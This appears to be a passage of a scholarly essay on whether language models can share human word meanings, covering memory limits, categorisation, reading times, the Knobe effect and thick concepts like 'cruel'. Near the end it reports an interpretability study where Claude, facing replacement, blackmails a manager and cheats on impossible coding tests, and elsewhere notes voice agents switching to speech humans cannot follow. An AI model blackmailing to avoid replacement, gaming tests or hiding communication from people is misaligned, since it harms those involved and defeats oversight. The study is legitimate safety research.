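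English speakers can describe two animals together as "a cat with a dog", using one word for each animal. An imaginary language might instead use "gol" for a cat's head together with a dog's head, and "nar" for the two bodies. Since heads usually come with bodies, "gol" would be a strong clue that "nar" was coming, and a listener would have to remember that clue. The English phrase avoids this.

Real languages seem to keep predictive information low. In all 61 languages that Futrell and Hahn tested, the sounds of real words had less of it than scrambled versions did. Adjective-noun combinations in 12 languages gave similar results. The evidence about meanings comes only from English. Ratings of how much a word involves each sense and part of the body were closely related to one another, but only weakly related to whether the word was singular or plural. The ratings were also more closely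 related within a word than between a verb and its object.

This evidence is more closely linked to working memory than the evidence from learning or storage, because it concerns what a listener has to remember from moment to moment. The link is still indirect, since Futrell and Hahn inferred a limit from the structure of languages without measuring anyone's memory. They also leave open how languages came to suit that limit. Moreover, the features of a cat occur together in the world, so the natural-category view would predict a word for cats whatever the listener's memory was like.

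Language models may benefit from the limits of human memory even if they don't share them. Futrell and Hahn suggest that the models have succeeded because languages are arranged to make the next word relatively easy to predict. Neural networks have trouble with artificial languages in which related information is far apart.

### Compression in models and people

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models keep less detail in their concepts than people do, although a model can refer back to far more text than a listener could hold in mind. They compared over 40 models with data from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture and birds.

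A program grouped the items according to how each model represented them internally. Groups from the models' best layers scored about 0.55 for agreement with the human categories, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical groups. Model size made little difference, with a 340-million-weight version of BERT scoring 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether a model represented "robin" as closer than "penguin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. This measures how a model represents words, not what it would answer if asked which bird is more typical. The test requires access to a model's internal representations, so the researchers could not run it on closed models such as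 GPT-5.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information more efficiently than people, who keep details that help them reason flexibly. Their score adds the information that a category gives about an item to the spread of items within the category, and a lower total is better. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, but the test favoured them. It measured spread by the items' positions in a model's internal space, and a clustering program had formed the models' groups by reducing that same spread.

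This also explains why the result need not conflict with the finding that colour vocabularies are nearly optimal. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured colours by how people see them and how often they need to mention them. Human categories may be efficient for human purposes but seem inefficient when a language model maps the meanings. A model's tendency to compress can't come from a small human working memory, because the model doesn't have one.

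Reading times show more directly how models and people process language differently. People read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict. Researchers measure how hard a word is to predict with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives the word. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit.

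In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that, in three families of language models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), the larger versions were better at predicting the next word but worse at predicting how long people spent reading it. In particular, they underestimated the time people spent on names. A name may appear often enough in a large model's training data for the model to predict it when most readers would not.

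In 2022, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues found that limiting models' access to earlier words can make them more like human readers. In 2025, Christian Clark, Oh and Schuler improved the match by training a model to give more weight to recent words. Both results suggest that human readers lose access to earlier words in a way that standard models do not. The trouble with names, however, comes from how much the models retain from training rather than how much of the text they can access while processing it.

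Neither difference shows that the models misunderstand the words. A doctor and a patient may take different amounts of time to read "ibuprofen" and still understand it to mean the same drug.

### Extending a word to new cases

An interpreter without human memory limits could still take account of them. A machine that stores a whole route can learn that drivers forget long lists of directions, and so give them one turn at a time. A machine with many sensors can work out which colours look alike to people. It can also learn from people which relatives they call "uncle", even if it could store a separate word for each one.

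It might still extend "uncle" differently to a new case. Suppose a child has two mothers, and someone asks whether the brother of the one who did not give birth is the child's uncle. Anyone who had learned "uncle" as "brother of a parent" would say yes. A system with plenty of storage might instead have a list of the relatives it had heard people call uncles. If this case was not on the list, the system would need another way to decide. So a memory limit that forces learners to find short rules could affect how they apply words to new cases.

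The experiments with networks suggest that machines also tend towards simple meanings, so a machine without human limits need not end up with long lists. The networks that learned quantifiers had to judge examples they had not seen in training, and they still did better with monotone meanings. The differences in typicality and reading times are real, but they are not differences in how new cases are judged.

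Machines that talked only to each other would have less reason to keep their words easy for people. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents, after establishing that neither was human, switched from English to sounds that no human could follow. A faster signal can carry the same concepts, so the switch doesn't show that the agents' categories had changed. But if such agents also invented new words, nothing would require those words to suit a listener who can hold only a few chunks in mind.

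A direct test would be to teach people and language models the same invented kin terms, then ask them about relatives not covered in the lessons. Half of the people would have to remember a string of digits throughout, leaving them less working memory for the task. If they extended the words by simpler rules than the others did, working memory would have a direct effect on meaning, and the models' answers would show whether they shared that effect. If everyone extended the words in the same way, limits of memory might still help to explain where such words came from, but an interpreter would not need those limits to use the words correctly.

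## Whether words for motives and values can be understood from outside

A machine can use "uncle" correctly without a human memory, because a family tree contains the facts it needs. Words like "spiteful" and "cruel" may be harder to share. People use them to decide whom to trust, forgive or avoid, and a system with no stake in those decisions might not recognize what the cases called "cruel" have in common. Even the use of "intentionally", which looks like a plain description of someone's state of mind, seems to depend partly on what the speaker approves of.

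### When people say "intentionally"

In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published a study of what people mean when they call an action intentional. They found five conditions. Suppose a boy breaks a neighbour's window with a stone. He did it intentionally if:

1. he wanted a certain result, such as frightening the neighbour;
2. he believed that breaking the window would lead to it;
3. he intended to break the window;
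4. he had the skill to hit it, so that the hit was not just luck;
5. he was aware of what he was doing as he threw.

The skill condition separates intending something from doing it intentionally. A woman who flips a penny and tries to get heads may intend that result, but people say she got heads intentionally only if they have evidence that she has learned how to do it.

In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar reports two replications of Malle and Knobe's first experiment, with 46 and 817 participants. People again agreed closely about which actions were intentional, and giving them a definition made no detectable difference.

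None of the five conditions refers to right or wrong, so an outsider who could work out what people want, believe and can do should be able to use the word as they do.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, showed that an outsider would often be wrong. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit, and starts the programme. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. In a second experiment, a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends a squad there, moving the soldiers either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it.

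| Story | Said a bad side effect was intentional | Said a good side effect was intentional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chairman (78 people) | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant (42 people) | 77% | 30% |

Neither man was trying to bring about the side effect, so by the five conditions most people should have said no every time. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the men deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional. He suggests that this difference explains the difference in how people use "intentionally".

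People might instead be avoiding a misleading remark. "He didn't harm the environment intentionally" sounds like an excuse, so someone who thinks the chairman deserves blame may be reluctant to say it, whatever she thinks he intended. Knobe notes that two of his critics, Adams and Steadman, accept his finding about how people use the word "intentionally" but question what it shows about their concept of intentional action. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, likewise reports that only some of the proposed explanations appeal to that concept. The dispute matters less for a machine that interprets conversation, because it has to predict when people will say "intentionally" whichever explanation is right.

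People in New York may not be typical, though. In 2017 Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat reported that the side-effect result did not appear in all of the eight cultures whose adults they studied. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu it was reversed, with people more likely to call the good side effect intentional. Follow-up experiments suggested that this might be related to the status of the person in the story. So even a word for a state of mind may partly reflect the interests of a particular community, as Williams said of "chaste".

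### Why people talk about one another

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues in *Origins of Human Communication* (2008) that human language grew out of cooperation. On his account, people communicate to request help, to inform others of things they would want to know, and to share feelings and attitudes. His evidence comes largely from gestures. Infants of about 12 months will point out an object that an adult is looking for, even when they don't want it themselves. Captive chimpanzees point mainly to get things. In an experiment Tomasello and Brian Hare published in 2004, chimpanzees found hidden food more easily when a person reached for it as a competitor than when a person pointed to it to help them. They seemed to understand what the person wanted but not that someone might be offering them information.

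The contrast with apes may be less sharp than this suggests. Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that wild chimpanzees in Uganda give more alarm calls about a snake when their companions have not seen it. Captive apes and human infants also grow up in very different conditions. And because the infants in these studies could hardly speak, connecting their motives with vocabulary requires a further inference. That inference is plausible, since people who rely on what others tell them have good reason to distinguish a lie from a mistake, or a promise from a prediction.

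The anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that language helps people keep track of one another. Monkeys and apes maintain their relationships by grooming, which is slow and involves one partner at a time. Primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups, and Dunbar estimated from this trend that human groups would have about 150 members. Nobody could groom that many companions, but a person can talk to several at once and hear news of people who aren't there.

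Dunbar and his colleagues listened to conversations in Britain and found that people spent about two-thirds of the time on social topics. In 2006 he, Alex Mesoudi and Andrew Whiten passed short texts along chains of people, each of whom rewrote the text from memory. People preserved more information about relations between people than about other subjects, though they remembered scandalous gossip no better than ordinary social events. The evidence for Dunbar's estimate that human social groups have about 150 members is much weaker. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2021, the range of uncertainty ran from fewer than five people to more than 500.

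Conversations in modern Britain show what people use language for now, not why it first evolved, but current use may matter more for vocabulary. If speakers make finer distinctions where they need them more, as the research on colour suggests, people who talk mostly about one another should have many words for motives and character.

### Emotion words across languages

Languages group feelings in different ways. In a 2019 paper, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared words for 24 emotions in 2,474 languages. They looked for words that cover two emotions, such as a Persian word for both grief and regret, and treated this as a sign that speakers see the two as related. The groupings varied widely between 20 language families, and families that were geographically close tended to be more alike. But in every family, the groupings depended mainly on whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant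 and whether it excites or calms the body.

The two distinctions probably reflect human bodies, while the differences between families reflect something else, such as history or customs. The method may also miss some variation, because researchers started from a list of English names for emotions and looked for translations. A feeling that English speakers do not distinguish would not be on the list.

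The anthropologist Catherine Lutz, who lived on the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk in the 1970s, reported that islanders use the word *song* for justified anger at someone who has broken a social rule, for example by failing to share. They have other words for irritation that nobody would approve of. A machine might learn to detect anger in a speaker's voice, but to tell whether it was *song*, it would also need to know the islanders' social rules.

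### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

*Song* both describes a feeling and approves of it. Philosophers call such concepts thick. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in 1985 for concepts that are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". If an act is cruel, that is usually a reason not to do it, but whether it is cruel depends on what happened. "Bad" is a thin concept because it evaluates an act and says almost nothing else about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a selfish act must involve someone putting herself ahead of others to some degree, whereas a bad act can be of any kind.

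The philosopher John McDowell used such concepts in 1981 to argue against separating the description from the evaluation. His argument, applied to "cruel", goes roughly as follows:

1. People who understand "cruel" can apply it to new cases that look nothing like the ones they learned from.
2. If all cruel acts shared a pattern that someone could describe without evaluating anything, an outsider could learn the pattern and ignore the disapproval.
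3. There may be no such pattern. A beating, a joke about a stammer and a week of silence at the dinner table might be grouped together only by someone who shares, or at least appreciates, the concern behind the word.
4. In that case, an outsider who lacked any sense of the concern could not go on to new cases as insiders do.

The third step is the claim that thick concepts are shapeless. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's point about agreement in judgements.

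"Shapeless" can mean that no short definition covers all the cases. This is probably true of "cruel", but also of "chair", and neural networks can recognise chairs without a definition. "Shapeless" can also mean that the cases have nothing in common apart from the evaluation. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn such words from a limited number of examples. If the examples had nothing in common, learners could only guess about the next case, and insiders would do no better than outsiders.

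McDowell could reply that the cases are alike in how they strike someone with the right concern. An instrument can pick out red surfaces once it has data on human colour vision. Similarly, a machine with a good model of what hurts people might find a pattern in cruel acts that it could not find from a list of movements and sounds alone.

The answer therefore depends on which descriptions the outsider may use. If he can talk about suffering, helplessness and indifference, he can see most of what cruel acts have in common, since they usually cause suffering and show indifference to it or pleasure in it. These terms are psychological and not obviously evaluative. But a dentist who has stopped noticing her patients' pain also causes suffering with some indifference, and whether she is cruel depends partly on whether she could have spared them. To decide, people have to judge how much concern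 she owed them.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that a thick concept can combine a description with a thin evaluation even if no description fits all the cases. The description specifies only a general type of property, and the evaluation determines which properties of that type count. For example, "selfish" might mean "wrong because it gives one's own interests more weight than one should". An outsider could understand every part of that analysis but could not identify selfish acts without a view about how much weight is too much.

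If Elstein and Hurka are right, understanding thick concepts takes no special insight beyond what understanding "wrong" takes. The outsider's task is still not much easier, because he has to predict where the insiders think selfishness begins. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for machines, arguing that evaluative judgements do not reduce to observable features. It proposes modelling each evaluative concept as a procedure for comparing options, and suggests that language models may already approximate the meanings of many such concepts.

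### Sharing a concern or modelling it

Williams accepted that outsiders need some grasp of the concern behind a thick word but denied that they have to share it. An anthropologist who lives with a community can learn to predict when its members will use such a word, including in new cases, if she can imagine why it matters to them. She may never use the word in her own voice. An atheist historian, for instance, can be very good at telling which remarks a court in 1650 would have called blasphemous.

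The philosopher A. W. Moore distinguishes between a disengaged and an engaged grasp of a concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the word applies and understand people who use it. An engaged grasp also requires being prepared to use the concept oneself, and so sharing the beliefs and values that give it a point. By this distinction, a machine could classify acts of cruelty perfectly and still have only a disengaged grasp of the concept.

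People who care little about others' suffering provide some evidence that a person can predict moral judgments without sharing the concern behind them. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Earlier work by James Blair had suggested that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral rules from conventions. But offenders may call everything wrong to make a good impression, so in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the advantage of doing so by telling them how many of the acts on a list broke moral rules. Offenders with higher psychopathy scores did no worse overall than those with lower scores.

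These experiments tested understanding of "wrong" more than of "cruel". Psychopaths are also not complete outsiders, since they have felt pain, resented insults and grown up among people who corrected them. Like blind people who use colour words, they lack only one source of the concept.

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) argues that language models already grasp constructions of human society such as morality and gender. Most of a model's training text comes from people who cared about these things and often explained them, so a model has had more opportunity to learn what they are than any anthropologist. Experiments are needed to test whether it uses what it has learned in the right way.

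### How language models judge blame and intention

In an early test reported in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 answered questions about Knobe's chairman hundreds of times. Its answers rated him as deserving a lot of blame in every run with the harmful side effect, and a lot of praise in 516 of 520 runs with the helpful one. Knobe's participants gave him very little praise, presumably because he had said that he didn't care about the side effect. GPT-3.5's answers seem to have depended on the outcome and not on his motive.

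*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models read 80 scenarios, half with bad side effects and half with good ones, and rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. In one scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies.

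| Rater | Bad side effects | Good side effects | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B before | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B after | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B before | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B after | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B before | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B after | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
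| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

The human figures come from an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios, so they are only a rough guide. All the fine-tuned models showed the human asymmetry, but the size of the gap varied widely, and the largest model's gap was nearly twice the human one.

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is present in ordinary text but that predicting text does not force a model to judge consistently, whereas fine-tuning does. A simpler possibility is that the models had already learned how people use "intentionally" but could not apply it in this format, as seems to have happened with Olmo 2 and colour names early in its training. Before fine-tuning, the averages were all fairly near the middle of the scale, as we would expect from models that mostly ignored the story and wrote down a number.

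The researchers also removed the effect by replacing the internal numbers in one layer of a fine-tuned model with those from the same model before fine-tuning. This reduced the gap to 0.03 or less in each of the three models they tried. Scores on four general tests mostly held up, although Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.46. Raimondi and colleagues treat the asymmetry as a bias and its removal as an improvement. But if the asymmetry is part of the English concept, a model without it would misunderstand what most English speakers mean when they say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

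These scenarios follow a pattern first published in 2003, so the models may have been trained on both the stories and the standard results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle new cases. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models' moral judgements often agree with people's but can change with the language or wording of the question. It also describes a finding that models justify moral views differently depending on the political identity mentioned in the prompt. The review interprets both findings as imitation rather than understanding. But a good anthropologist would also give different reasons when speaking for different groups, so the more worrying result is that irrelevant changes of wording can alter the models' judgements.

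In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to testing thick words by asking models whether words such as "polite" or "rude" fitted the person in a short scenario. The models did much worse on scenarios chosen for their difficulty, but they were far weaker than today's models. Nobody seems to have tested recent models on the kind of case that matters most to McDowell, such as an apparent kindness that insiders recognise as cruel.

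### Emotion concepts inside Claude

A model's answers can't show whether it has anything like a concern behind them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with a list of 171 emotion words, including some for motives, such as "greedy" and "spiteful":

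1. Claude wrote short stories about a character who felt each emotion, 12 for each of 100 topics. The instructions told it never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.
2. The researchers recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed the stories and averaged them for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The result for each emotion was a vector that marks a direction in the model's internal space.

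They then measured how strongly each vector was active while Claude read other texts. In one test, a user says he feels great because a painkiller has stopped his pain. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and kept the other words the same, the vector for "terrified" became more active, although the user was still cheerful. So the vector responded to the danger and not just to emotional language.

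For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the largest difference between the vectors correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people found the emotion, and the second largest at 0.66 with how intense they found it. Jackson and colleagues found two similar distinctions across languages. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by the vectors' structure, since a much simpler program might find a similar one in the words alone.

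Their experiments on behaviour are more informative. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the manager in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the test too often. The table shows how often the model tried to blackmail the manager when they added or subtracted a small amount of a vector from its internal numbers.

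| Change to the model | Rate of blackmail |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

The vectors' effects are more specific than making the model behave better or worse. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A moderate amount of "angry" increased it, but with a large amount the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the researchers went from subtracting "desperate" to adding it, and the model sometimes cheated without showing any emotion in what it wrote.

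Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of an emotion concept lead it to behave like a person with that emotion. They do not claim that it feels anything. The model uses the same representations for the emotions of the user, of characters in stories and of the assistant it plays. This makes it harder to separate modelling a motive from having one, because a representation that the model probably learned for predicting other people's behaviour also affects its own.

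It still falls short of a concern in Moore's sense. People who hate cruelty go on hating it while they think about something else, but the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one, though they may have missed it. In one transcript that looks more like a concern, the "angry" vector was active while Claude considered a request to get more money out of young, poorer gamblers, and Claude then refused. The researchers chose this transcript from those where the vector was most active, so it does not show how often this happens.

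The model's preferences are better evidence of a lasting disposition. When asked to choose between activities, it made largely the same choices as before fine-tuning, except that it now consistently ranked harmful tasks lower. This is at least a stable tendency to avoid harm. It is unclear whether the tendency depends on recognising what is wrong with harmful tasks or just the kind of request that training discouraged.

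### What success on new cases would refute

The internet is full of judgements about what is cruel, so a made-up word would make a fairer test. Players in a long game could share a limited supply of water and come to use the word "tavish" for behaviour they resent, such as washing a boat in a dry month, refusing a thirsty visitor or boasting about a full tank. Researchers could give some models only a list of cases and others the same list with an explanation of why the players care, then ask both groups about other cases that the players had judged separately.

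If the models could extend "tavish" from the list alone, the word would not be shapeless to an outsider. If only the models given the explanation succeeded, that would support Williams, because they would have needed to understand the concern but not to depend on the water. Either result would count against the claim that only people who share a concern can extend the word. Failure by both groups would support that claim only if human outsiders given the same information also failed, since a model might fail for many other reasons.

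A machine's success in applying these words would not refute Moore, because he allows that a disengaged observer could get every case right. It also would not show that two speakers mean the same thing whenever they use the same word. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a user and a model may both talk about "fairness" while applying different criteria. If the model gives in whenever the user insists, their apparent agreement will hide the difference. If it explains why it changed or kept its answer, the user can find out what it was counting as fair.

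The difference between predicting and caring matters most when people have not yet made up their minds. A woman who asks whether it is cruel to farm octopuses may want to know what most people would say, and a machine that predicts people's judgments can tell her. If she is trying to decide for herself, the prediction gives her little reason to agree with them. A machine that does not care about octopuses could still help her by describing how they live and what they probably feel, but it would have to know which facts bear on cruelty in a case that few people have discussed.
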